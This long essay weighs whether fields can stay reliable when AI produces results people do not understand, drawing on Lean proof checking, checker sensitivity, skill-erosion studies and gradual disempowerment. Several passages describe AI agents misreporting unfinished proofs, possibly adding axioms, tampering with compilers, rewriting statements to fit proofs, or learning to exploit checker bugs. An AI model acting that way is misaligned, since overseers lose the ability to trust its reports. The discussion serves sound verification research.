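The premise about repair is most secure where a machine can check a whole chain of results, currently in parts of mathematics and some software. Elsewhere it holds only if there are good batches to choose from or if repairs are accurate and take little effort, and a 1% error rate is too high for long chains. The premise about understanding fits the evidence so far, since the measured gains from AI explanations are small and those from shorter proofs eventually stop. It would fail if most new results turned out to be variations on a few ideas that people could learn.

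## Whether reliable checking needs people who understand

The argument that a field can stay reliable while hardly anyone understands its results depends on experts noticing errors. Those experts mostly learned to do this by studying results until they understood them. If fewer people study results this way, checking may get worse, and the field's reported error rate may not show it.

### What a checker has to know

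One line in Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture illustrates the knowledge a checker needs. The conjecture implies that equal spheres can fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales showed that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where *c* is a constant. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that in 2017 N. Scharf noticed that Hales's version allows each packing to have its own *c*, whereas the intended statement has a single constant that works for all packings.

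A proof assistant cannot determine which version people wanted. Here the 74% limit holds under either version, because *c*/*r* shrinks to zero as *r* grows, even if *c* differs from packing to packing. But someone had to notice the difference and work out that it was harmless, which requires a good understanding of what the conjecture says, though not of the hundreds of pages that prove it.

Checkers also need to know the subject to decide what counts as an error. For example, only someone who knows what a conjecture is about can tell that refuting it with a one-element group misses the point.

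People often notice oddities while looking for something else. A referee who reads a proof line by line also finds out whether the theorem makes sense. Kallel and El Louadi point out that this incidental check disappears when machines take over the line-by-line reading.

Repairing a proof takes similar judgement. Someone might fix a faulty one by adding an assumption to the theorem. Lean can confirm that the new version is correct, but only people who know what the theorem is for can say whether the assumption rules out the cases they cared about.

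Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this work remained in the ten results that OpenAI released in August. The Lean proofs are 379 times larger than the formal statements (20.6 megabytes against 55.6 kilobytes). The statement of one result, on a conjecture by Alain Connes, is 223 lines long, which the right expert could read in an afternoon. But the formal statements introduce 218 definitions of their own, which the Mathlib community has not vetted. One definition in the Connes statement describes a property of groups by how a group can act on certain spaces, but considers only spaces up to a certain size. A specialist has to judge whether that limit matters. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI systems, but no human specialist, had compared the statements with the original problems.

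Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that the groups in the Connes proof lack a property that the conjecture requires. Others disagreed, and some asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, the dispute was unresolved. But Kallel and El Louadi say that the formal statement includes the required property in its standard form. If so, and if Lean had no relevant bug, Lean had already verified that the groups have the property, and the critic was wrong on that point. The statement's other definitions could still be wrong. To settle whether the groups have the property, people needed to understand what the code states and what Lean's check covers, but not how the groups are built.

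### When the reported error rate stays the same

Suppose that 1% of a field's results are wrong and its checkers catch 90% of the errors, so they report an error rate of 0.9%. Some years later, 2% of the results are wrong but the checkers catch only 45% of the errors, so they still report 0.9%.

In 100,000 results, the checkers find 900 errors both times. The number they miss rises from 100 to 1,100.

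The reported error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the checkers' sensitivity (the share of errors they catch), so nobody can work out the true rate from the reported one without knowing the sensitivity. If checkers lose skill, the machine's work can therefore appear to improve when it hasn't. For example, if the true rate stays at 1% while sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, the reported rate halves.

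A sample in which checkers find no errors has the same weakness, because checkers who can't detect errors would also find none. If checkers catch every error, 300 clean checks put the error rate below about 1%. If they catch 90% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.1%, and if they catch 45%, it rises to 2.2%. Checkers who catch 45% would need about 665 clean checks to bring the limit back to 1%.

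### Planting known errors

To measure sensitivity during ordinary work, someone can alter correct proofs so that a step in each one fails, then mix them with the other results without telling the checkers which ones were altered. If the checkers catch 45 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 45%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 55%. Dividing the reported 0.9% by 0.45 gives a true error rate of 2%.

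Smaller tests are less precise. If checkers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their sensitivity could be from 68% to 99%. Larger tests take a long time, because a planted error takes about as long to study as a real result. At Kogler's pace of ten days per proof, a pair would spend nearly three years on 100 of them.

A test with planted errors covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Suppose half of the real errors are slips in algebra, which checkers catch 90% of the time, and half are formal statements that do not mean what people intended, which they catch 10% of the time. The checkers then catch 50% of real errors overall. If the testers plant only slips in algebra, they will estimate that figure at 90%. From a reported error rate of 0.9%, they will infer a true rate of 1%, when it is really 1.8%. Before Hansen's team compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean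 code, few people would have thought to plant a formal proof that differs from the written one.

Testers can partly get around this by having two people check the same results separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The first person caught 30 of the second person's 36 errors, which suggests a sensitivity of about 83%. This method uses real errors, so nobody has to imagine them beforehand. But it overestimates sensitivity if both people tend to miss the same errors, as they might if they learned the subject from the same AI model.

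### The 1979 argument about proof as a social process

Computer scientists were arguing about unread proofs long before AI could write them. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) opposed a movement to prove programs correct with formal logic. The movement's supporters wanted programming to be as certain as mathematics, but the paper argued that mathematicians do not get their certainty from formal logic.

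In their account, a proof is a message, and a mathematician who finds one looks for someone who will listen. If friends find it believable, the mathematician writes it up, and referees read it before it reaches a wider audience. Readers then put it in their own words, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other subjects. Each of these activities is a chance to find a mistake, and confidence in the theorem grows gradually. The great majority of theorems never get this far because hardly anyone reads them.

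Even motivated readers can miss errors, as one of the paper's own examples shows. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, although at least one proof had to be wrong. A third group then found another proof that supported the American result. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a complicated proof does little by itself to make a theorem believable. The example also suggests that experts can be poor at detecting errors in long calculations, which is where a proof assistant would help most.

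De Millo and colleagues thought that formal verifications of programs would never go through this social process, because they are too long and dull for anyone to read. They also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever report that a complex real program was correct. The second prediction has held up poorly, at least for mathematics, where Lean has accepted 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. Their paper also drew objections at the time. According to a note on *Letter to the Editor*, a 1979 reply in the same journal, the paper made some excellent observations but treated the most naive supporters of verification as if they represented the rest.

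Other arguments in the paper have held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so someone has to make an informal step from one to the other. A check against a specification is also worth less if programmers keep changing the specification to fit the program. Checking a proof is likewise worth less when one AI model writes both the formal statement and the proof, because the model could change the statement to fit the proof. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because the statement was in Mathlib before the proof was written.

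De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so any failure is a disaster. The designers of Euclid, a programming language, left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. A field might likewise stop training people to read proofs because it expects Lean to check them all.

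In 1988 James Fetzer developed the point about the informal step, and Kallel and El Louadi apply his version to mathematics. A machine can only compare formal objects, so before it can check that a formal statement matches the question people have in mind, someone must write that question down formally. Someone then has to check that this second formal statement matches the question, which raises the same problem. Software can make this easier, for instance by showing where two translations disagree, but eventually a person has to judge the match without a formal check.

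### The 2026 objections

DeMillo and Lipton revived the argument in November 2026, in response to OpenAI's October release. Their objections concern specification, regress and utility.

The objection from specification is that people may not know what they mean by a theorem until they have worked with it for a long time. Leonhard Euler stated that the numbers of corners (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*) of a solid with flat faces satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the formula gives 0 for a solid picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it. Euler lacked the concepts to describe such solids, so he had not excluded them. Mathematicians needed about another hundred years of counterexamples and argument to settle on a definition for which the formula is true.

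If a machine had formalised Euler's theorem in 1750, someone would have had to choose a definition of a solid without the benefit of that argument. A definition that was too broad would have included the picture frame, and the proof would have failed. One that was too narrow might have let the proof succeed for cubes and pyramids but left out most of the solids people cared about.

The regress objection is that every checker needs a checker. To trust a Lean proof, people have to trust Lean's kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel into a running program, and the operating system it runs on. The computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in 1984 that reading a program's code is not enough to trust it, because the tools that compile the code may be corrupt. DeMillo and Lipton add that in formal logic a single false statement is enough to prove anything. If one got into a shared library,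 every later theorem that used the library would be in doubt.

The objection from utility is that even a perfectly checked proof is nearly worthless if nobody can read it, because people cannot take ideas from it. This is mainly a reason to value understanding for its own sake. But it also bears on reliability, because people who use a proof's ideas on other problems sometimes find that the ideas don't work, and a proof that nobody uses never gets this test.

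### Checkers that people can understand

A natural reply to the regress objection is that people can understand the checker even when they cannot understand the proof. A kernel has thousands of lines of code, compared with 17 million in the original Riemann proof, and it stays the same size however many proofs it checks. Programmers can also write several kernels independently, as they did with those that checked the Riemann proof. A few dozen competent people might therefore be enough to keep the checkers reliable for an entire field.

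Lean's developers had to deal with a serious failure in July 2026, when Lean and the independent checker nanoda both accepted an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar had made the disproof with AI assistance and published it that month.

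According to the release notes for Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the bug that affected Lean's kernel, but it had an unrelated one. The evidence therefore does not support DeMillo and Lipton's claim that nanoda failed because it shared Lean's "architectural blind spots". In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on a web forum, skybrian quotes a more detailed analysis by Lean's developers. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda checked that part but failed to verify a name elsewhere, and the disproof exploited both faults. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the disproof.

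Another checker, lean4lean, did have Lean's bug, because its programmers had adapted the relevant part from the official kernel. Independent checkers therefore protect against such bugs, but only if their programmers have not copied code from one another.

If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 10,000, and their bugs are unrelated, both will accept about one in 100 million. This estimate is reasonable for accidental errors but far too optimistic when someone builds a file to exploit both bugs at once. An AI system that developers reward for getting proofs accepted might learn to look for such combinations. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that nanoda's bug had become known just before, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report.

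The response to the bug supports the reply in one respect. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. None of them needed to understand the Collatz conjecture to do this. But the claim that exposed the bug concerned one of the best-known problems in mathematics, so it was bound to attract suspicion. A false lemma in an obscure subject might have gone unnoticed for longer.

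Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that programmers have found similar bugs in many proof assistants and may well find more. Someone has to keep looking for them, so the small body of expertise this requires has to last.

People also need some expertise to run the checks properly. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes AI agents that reported a finished formal proof when steps were still missing. It warns that agents could also add unauthorised axioms or tamper with the software that compiles the proof. The remedy is to run the final check somewhere the agents cannot reach, which takes knowledge of computers but not of the theorem.

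The specification objection is harder to answer in this way. Knowing the kernel does not help anyone read a definition of a group property, and each branch of mathematics needs its own readers. Developers could reduce the work by using Mathlib's definitions wherever possible, as Kallel and El Louadi recommend, since nobody needs to recheck a definition for each theorem once many people have vetted it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them, partly by trying them on many automatically generated cases. Such a test could show that a definition of a solid includes picture frames, but someone would still have to decide whether it should.

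A field could, in principle, keep enough people who understand its definitions and statements while nobody understands most of its proofs. This would satisfy the argument for reliability without understanding, but it is unclear how long it could last. Mathematicians usually learn what a definition is good for by using it in proofs, and the history of Euler's formula suggests that they also discover bad definitions that way. A generation that only reads statements might be able to repeat the accepted definitions without being able to judge a new one.

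### Fields without a formal checker

Outside mathematics and parts of software, a physical test can sometimes replace the kernel's check. De Millo and colleagues cite SYNCHEM, a program from the 1970s that planned how to make organic chemicals. If its recipe produced the chemical, it worked, and no proof could improve on that. They also mention the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which programmers knew from tests to be better than the original version years before anyone could prove it. People can thus rely on a method without understanding why it works if they can try it and see clearly whether it succeeded.

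Such tests work best when the outcome is quick and unambiguous. A laboratory can measure a protein's shape and compare it with a prediction. It takes far longer to learn whether a drug has a rare side effect or whether a program's design will make it hard to change in five years. Until the outcome is known, people have to rely on an expert's judgement, which others can't inspect the way they can inspect a small piece of code.

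Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary engineer, Alice, who reviews an AI assistant's advice on software design. She can look up its claims about the official documentation, but she will find it much harder to check the habits of reasoning behind its advice, which may come from good engineers or from outdated practice. Even for factual claims, consulting sources does not eliminate errors. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which specialised legal AI tools that consult documents still gave false or unsupported information in at least 17% of queries.

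Another AI model could check the advice, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Lean avoids this problem because its checker uses no AI. Liu and colleagues propose instead that AI systems write out their reasoning as separate claims, each with its evidence and limits, so that people can approve or correct each one. This could save Alice time, and later users would benefit from her corrections. But it would work only as long as there are people like Alice who can tell good engineering from bad.

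The reply about small, understandable checkers therefore applies only in some areas. Where outcomes are slow to appear or hard to interpret, checking depends on the skill of individual experts, so it matters whether using AI weakens that skill.

### Whether AI assistance weakens the skills that checkers need

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the programming experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a ten-minute warm-up, they had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

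According to Anthropic's account of the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one experiment in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a checker needs most. The people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learned.

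How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more able or curious ones may have asked better questions.

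The quiz came right after the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted. The participants were also learning something new, and experts who already have a skill might keep it even if they use AI every day.

A study of doctors is more relevant to that question. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. One purpose of a colonoscopy is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and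 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and nobody knows how many had adenomas, so the fall could mean either that the doctors had become worse at finding growths or that fewer of the later patients had any. The reported error rate in mathematics has the same problem, which planted errors would resolve in principle. Researchers cannot plant growths in patients, but they could test doctors on recorded examinations that contain known growths. Until someone repeats the finding with a stronger design, it is a reason for concern but not proof that AI assistance erodes expert skill.

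It can be hard to tell from everyday work whether people are losing skill, because someone who learns with AI and someone who lets AI do the work may produce the same output. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied this using records from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, between 2018 and 2025. The site does not stop people from using AI. Yao linked its records to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds that admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. This is observational evidence about ambitious programmers, but it suggests that fields could use supervised tests without AI to find competent checkers.

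If newcomers do learn less, the skill of their experienced colleagues may hide the problem for years. Suppose a field's checkers all catch 90% of errors and work for forty years, so that one in forty retires each year. If every newcomer caught only 45%, a far larger drop than Shen and Tamkin's results would suggest, the field's checkers would still catch an average of about 79% of errors after ten years and 68% after twenty. Tests with planted errors would reveal the decline much sooner if the field reported newcomers' scores separately.

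## What is lost when results are reliable and not understood

Heidari and Mohseni open their paper by imagining an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. People could ask it for a vaccine against a new virus, a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture or the structure of a protein. Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the oracle's answers. But nobody who relied on it could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

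Understanding can help people catch the mistakes that real AI systems make. With an oracle that makes none, the remaining question is whether understanding matters for any other reason. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for valuing understanding: it is an achievement worth having for its own sake, it lets people foresee and repair failures, and a society cannot contest or direct what it does not understand. They assume only that AI does the tasks of science better than people, not that it is infallible, so the oracle is a harder test for all three reasons.

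### Understanding as an achievement

People often value doing things that machines do better. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis points out that humans still go to the gym even though industrial robots are far stronger than they are.

*The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, asks whether readers would be satisfied by a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP that they could not understand. P ≠ NP is the claim that for some problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Most computer scientists already believe this, so confirmation alone would change little of what they do, and they would still want to know why no fast method exists for these problems.

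Reliability does not weaken this reason, since someone who only receives correct answers has not achieved understanding. But the reason doesn't establish how much the loss matters. Few people would ever understand a proof of P ≠ NP, and a critic could say that their satisfaction justifies studying it as a hobby but not spending public research money on it.

The oracle would not stop anyone from trying to understand its answers, either. Scientists already learn this way from experiments, which show what happens and leave people to work out why. A biologist could ask the oracle what would happen if a cell lacked a certain protein, and ask thousands of such questions in a week. People might end up understanding more than they do now. They would lose the achievement only if the explanations were beyond them or if they stopped looking.

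### Foreseeing and repairing failures

If the oracle is always right, nobody needs understanding to find its errors. Heidari and Mohseni accept a similar point about real systems, saying that if people could verify that an AI system was reliable and had the right aims, this reason for seeking understanding would matter less, but the other two would matter as much as before.

A correct answer can still lead to harm if no one asks a necessary follow-up question. Suppose the oracle correctly predicts that a certain dose of lithium will steady a patient's mood. A month later the patient starts taking ibuprofen, which slows the kidneys' removal of lithium, and the same dose becomes dangerous. Asking the oracle about ibuprofen would have revealed the danger. A doctor who knows that the kidneys remove lithium has a reason to ask, even without knowing how lithium affects mood.

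One could reply that the doctor should ask the oracle what she has overlooked. If it can answer such an open question, she needs much less understanding to keep her patient safe. The strength of this reason therefore depends on whether the oracle only answers narrow questions or can also point out which ones to ask.

Reliability also doesn't guarantee access. The company that runs the oracle might go bankrupt or refuse to serve some countries. An archive of old answers would contain vaccines for known viruses, but somebody would have to design a vaccine for the next virus. Heidari and Mohseni argue that, in the extreme, human survival requires people who can reconstruct, revise or replace the systems everyone depends on. This is a good argument for keeping some understanding as insurance, though it applies much more to vaccines and power grids than to most theorems. That insurance requires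 enough people who can rebuild what matters, even if some results remain unexplained.

### Contesting and directing what people do with results

Heidari and Mohseni's remaining reason is that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue. In their view, people who control nature without understanding it do not govern themselves, because they cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

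People have no reason to contest an answer that is certain to be right, but they still have to choose which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Heidari and Mohseni think this would be true even if an AI system had perfect information about everyone's values. They compare this case to an election whose result a machine can predict with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

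The comparison supports leaving decisions to people, but people can often decide without knowing why the relevant facts hold. For example, a town council choosing between two flood defences needs to know what each would cost, how often each would fail and whose land would flood. The oracle could supply all of this, and the councillors would not have to understand the hydraulics.

The councillors would need reasons if they asked the oracle which defence was better, because that question has no correct answer until someone decides how to weigh farmland against houses. If the oracle only named a defence, they could not tell what weights it had used, and so could not object to them. This reason for wanting understanding therefore still applies where a recommendation combines facts with value judgements. It has little bearing on pure mathematics, since self-government does not depend on knowing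 why the zeros of the zeta function lie where they do.

### The gradual loss of human influence

Heidari and Mohseni also claim that a society that can act on the world but no longer understands it gradually cedes control to the systems it relies on. They cite *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden takeover by AI.

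Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures come to serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They consider it at least as important that these systems depend on human work and thought. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them. One that needs soldiers and police cannot treat the population they come from too badly.

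If AI systems did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Competition would speed up this shift, because companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that did not, and countries would face similar pressure. Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid its unemployed citizens an income, those citizens would rely on the state for money, but the state would no longer depend on them.

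Kulveit and colleagues say that this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its instructions required, so their argument still applies when the systems are reliable.

Markets could become too complex for people to regulate, and citizens might need AI to make sense of laws that AI had written. Anyone reviewing a government decision might also have to rely on AI. One proposed remedy is to require that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own. Another proposal is to track how complex legislation becomes, as a rough sign of whether people can follow it.

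But in their account, people lose influence mainly because institutions stop needing them. Citizens who understood every law could still lose influence if the government did not need their taxes or labour. Few taxpayers today understand tax law in detail, yet governments still have to take them into account. Better understanding might still help people notice the change in time to resist it. The paper therefore only partly supports Heidari and Mohseni's claim about understanding.

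Another, more general objection to scenarios of this kind is that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes. If progress stalled for long enough, institutions might still need people for some kinds of work, and those people would keep some of their influence.

### What waiting for an explanation would cost

The strongest case for using answers without understanding them comes from medicine. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year and regulators delayed it for three years until someone could explain how it works, 30,000 people would die who could have lived. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and hardly anyone would say they should have operated on conscious patients until they had one. They still prescribe lithium without a full account of how it works.

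Chess players benefit from unexplained answers too. Jeannot notes that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine selects a move in a complex position, and that people trust the move because the engine wins. Players prepare their openings with engines and win games with moves they would not have found themselves.

Most people also rely on something like an oracle already. They accept vaccines because they trust the experts, even though they can't say how vaccines work. If a machine were just as reliable, a patient would notice no difference. Bessis expects the public to react the same way to an unreadable proof of a famous theorem, since most people already find all of mathematics unintelligible.

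Heidari and Mohseni reply that people can use a treatment while still working to understand it. Regulators can approve a drug once clinical trials show that it works, and researchers can keep studying why, so nobody in the example has to die waiting for an explanation. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that in an extreme emergency, people may reasonably put speed ahead of understanding in the research itself.

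This reply addresses the delay but not the other research that is given up. A researcher who spends five years explaining a drug that already works could have spent them looking for another drug. Heidari and Mohseni admit this and think the three reasons for valuing understanding justify the loss. They are probably right about a drug that millions of people take, because someone who knows how it works may foresee which patients it will harm. The case for spending those five years would be weaker if researchers could consult an infallible oracle.

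Anaesthesia and lithium are also less like the oracle than they seem. Early anaesthetists did not know how ether acts on the brain, but they could see whether a patient was unconscious, reduce the dose, and stop if breathing weakened. They lacked one explanation but had many others, so we can learn little from their success about a world in which nobody could explain anything.

Chess players can't use an engine during an ordinary tournament game. A memorised move helps until the opponent plays something unexpected, and then the player has to know what the move was for. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's choices seem to have learned something they could use in new positions, even if they could not put it into words. Players therefore get much of the benefit of engines by improving their own understanding of the game.

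### Whether an unexplained archive is progress

If people wrote down all the oracle's answers, they would have an enormous archive of correct results that nobody could explain. Philosophers disagree about whether science would have progressed. As Heidari and Mohseni describe the positions, Alexander Bird holds that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge, while Finnur Dellsén holds that science progresses when scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world.

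If machines added a million correct results in a year and people came to understand 300 of them, the year would be extraordinary for science on Bird's account but might be ordinary on Dellsén's. If another year brought no new results of this kind, but someone found a single idea that explained fifty known facts, Dellsén would count this as substantial progress. Bird could also count it as progress, because the explanation is itself new knowledge, but it might look small beside a million results.

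Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén, calling an unexplained result potential progress. It becomes actual progress once members of the community can explain it, criticise it and build on it.

Dellsén's definition of progress mentions prediction as well as explanation, so it may still include the archive. A biologist who looks up a protein's shape in the archive may be able to predict which drugs will attach to it. If looking up the shape is enough for her to grasp how to make that prediction, the archive is progress on Dellsén's account as well as Bird's. If she must also be able to work out or justify the shape, most of the archive is not yet progress on Dellsén's account.

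Bird thinks a community can know something that none of its members knows. On his account, the results in an archive that scientists can search and rely on could count as their knowledge, even if nobody has read most of them.

### Bessis on theorems as evidence of new ideas

Bessis believes that mathematicians have long given jobs and prizes to people who proved difficult theorems, although they mostly valued and needed the new concepts those people invented. This worked because hardly anyone could solve a famous problem without inventing a concept. A solved conjecture was therefore evidence of a new idea, and that evidence was very hard to fake.

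His own career is an example. He made his name by proving a well-known conjecture about groups generated by reflections. He thinks he did better work in a paper he never submitted to a journal, which introduced the definitions that made the proof possible. Other mathematicians later used the language of that paper in a 700-page book.

AI can now prove theorems without giving people a concept they can use. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a library that people can follow, such as Mathlib, and a collection he calls "Mathslop", made up of results people know are correct from proofs no human has ever understood.

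He also describes how an unexplained result can leave a field with less understanding than it would otherwise have. Volunteers had spent years formalising Viazovska's proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. In early 2026 the start-up Math Inc built on their work and announced a complete formal version of about 200,000 lines. Someone still had to turn it into general definitions and theorems that others could reuse, but whoever did this would no longer get credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalisation, advised young people to choose less glamorous projects that AI companies were less likely to ruin.

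Bessis once had a similar effect without AI. After leaving academia, he announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, and he never wrote up the proof. He thinks claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write up a proof. An oracle could have the same effect on every open problem at once. People could still study its proofs, but many who would have found an explanation while competing to solve a problem might never start.

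One mathematics professor who commented under the essay doubted that colleagues are so attached to theorems. In this professor's experience, mathematicians care more about what someone brings to their intellectual community. If so, they may be willing to reward explanation once theorems become easy to produce. Bessis replied that many mathematicians value teaching and exposition but still favour candidates with difficult theorems when they hire.

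Bessis thinks people should sometimes use a result before they understand it. He would accept spending ten billion dollars on computing to solve the equations for containing a hot plasma if this brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. He feared that within a year an AI company would spend billions on a two-million-line Lean proof of it, though he did not expect exactly this to happen.

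Alpöge's 17-million-line proof, released that November, supports only part of Bessis's argument. Within ten days, people could state one of the proof's central ideas. The theorem was still evidence that someone or something had found a new idea, but no longer good evidence that a person had mastered that idea.

Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), also deny that correctness is what makes a proof valuable. They call a proof correct if someone could in principle write it in a formal system. They argue that correctness in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem seems to be valuable despite being incorrect, since later mathematicians kept using its methods.

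The mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2022), in *Opinion 182*, takes nearly the opposite view to Bessis. He calls "conceptual", human-centred pure mathematics detrimental to mathematics as a whole and wants people instead to do experimental mathematics, which relies heavily on computers. He was criticising an essay by Avigad, whom he accused of human supremacism. Avigad (2022), in *Jeremy Avigad's response to Opinion 182*, replied that he had thought he was defending computation, and had wanted to describe and explore a common view.

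Zeilberger wrote four years before Bessis, but his position suggests an answer to Bessis. If mathematicians care too much about a human style of explanation, they lose little when computers produce results without it. This argument is most convincing when someone needs the result for another purpose, as in the fusion example, where Bessis agrees. It is less convincing for a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, because most experts already believe it and hope to learn from finding out why it is true.

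## Dividing human study between the two aims

When experts can study only a few hundred results out of thousands, which ones they should choose depends on the purpose of the study. Estimating an error rate requires a random sample, in which a minor lemma is as likely to be chosen as a famous theorem. People who want to understand a field do better to start with results that many others rely on, that contain new ideas, or that would do a lot of harm if they were wrong.

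In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates gives the example of an AI system that might prove that the square of a number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of a number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on. Someone who understands one of these proofs understands them all, but someone estimating an error rate has to count them separately, because any of them could contain a mistake.

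Different reasons for wanting to understand a result can also favor studying different results. Nobody needs OpenAI's 7/8 theorem about the zeta function any more, but its method may still be useful elsewhere. A drug that millions of people take might work in a familiar way and give researchers no new ideas, but it would still be worth studying because its failure could harm so many people.

### A budget of 300 units

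Suppose a field has 10,000 new results, including 20 that many of the others rely on. Its experts have 300 units of time. Checking a result takes 1 unit and understanding it takes 10.

If the experts spend all their time on random checks and find no errors, they can put the error rate below about 1%. On average, their sample will include only 0.6 of the 20 important results, and it has a 54% chance of including none. An error rate of 1% would mean 100 wrong results, so all 20 important results could be wrong even if the experts find no errors in their sample.

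If they make only 100 checks, the limit rises to about 3%, but they have 200 units left, enough to understand all 20. They should leave those 20 out of the error-rate estimate because they did not choose them at random.

| Random checks | Highest plausible error rate if all are clean | Results understood |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 10 |
| 150 | 2% | 15 |
| 100 | 3% | 20 |
| 0 | no limit | 30 |

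Going from 100 checks to 200 halves the limit but leaves the experts time to understand ten fewer results. The next hundred checks reduce that number by another ten and lower the limit by only half a percentage point. The value of these extra checks depends on how low the error rate must be. If a journal will reject the whole batch unless the error rate is below 1%, 100 clean checks are too few. If it would accept the batch at 3%, the other 200 checks won't affect its decision, and the experts might as well spend that time understanding the important results.

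Zhu and colleagues point out that how much a person needs to understand depends on who they are and what they want to do. If an outline of each important result is enough and takes 5 units to learn, the experts can learn all 20 and still make 200 checks.

Checks take less time when Lean has verified the proofs, because people then only have to read the formal statements. If each check takes a tenth of a unit, 300 checks use 30 units and leave enough time to understand 27 results. The two aims therefore compete least for people's time in the parts of mathematics where machines do most of the checking, and most in fields such as medicine, where every check takes a lot of time.

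This budget requires experts to know already which 20 results matter, which is hard to judge when results are new because hardly anything relies on them yet. Random checks can help a little, since a checker who finds a promising idea can recommend that result for closer study.

### Heidari and Mohseni's four rules

Heidari and Mohseni accept that people will use results that nobody understands, and they propose four rules for managing such results. One is that a paper reporting an AI-found result should carry a label stating whether any human can explain why the result holds. Journals could easily require this. They prefer the label to relying on authors' accounts of how they used AI. Anyone can question an author who claims to understand a result, whereas there is no way to see whether a researcher formed an opinion before or after consulting a model.

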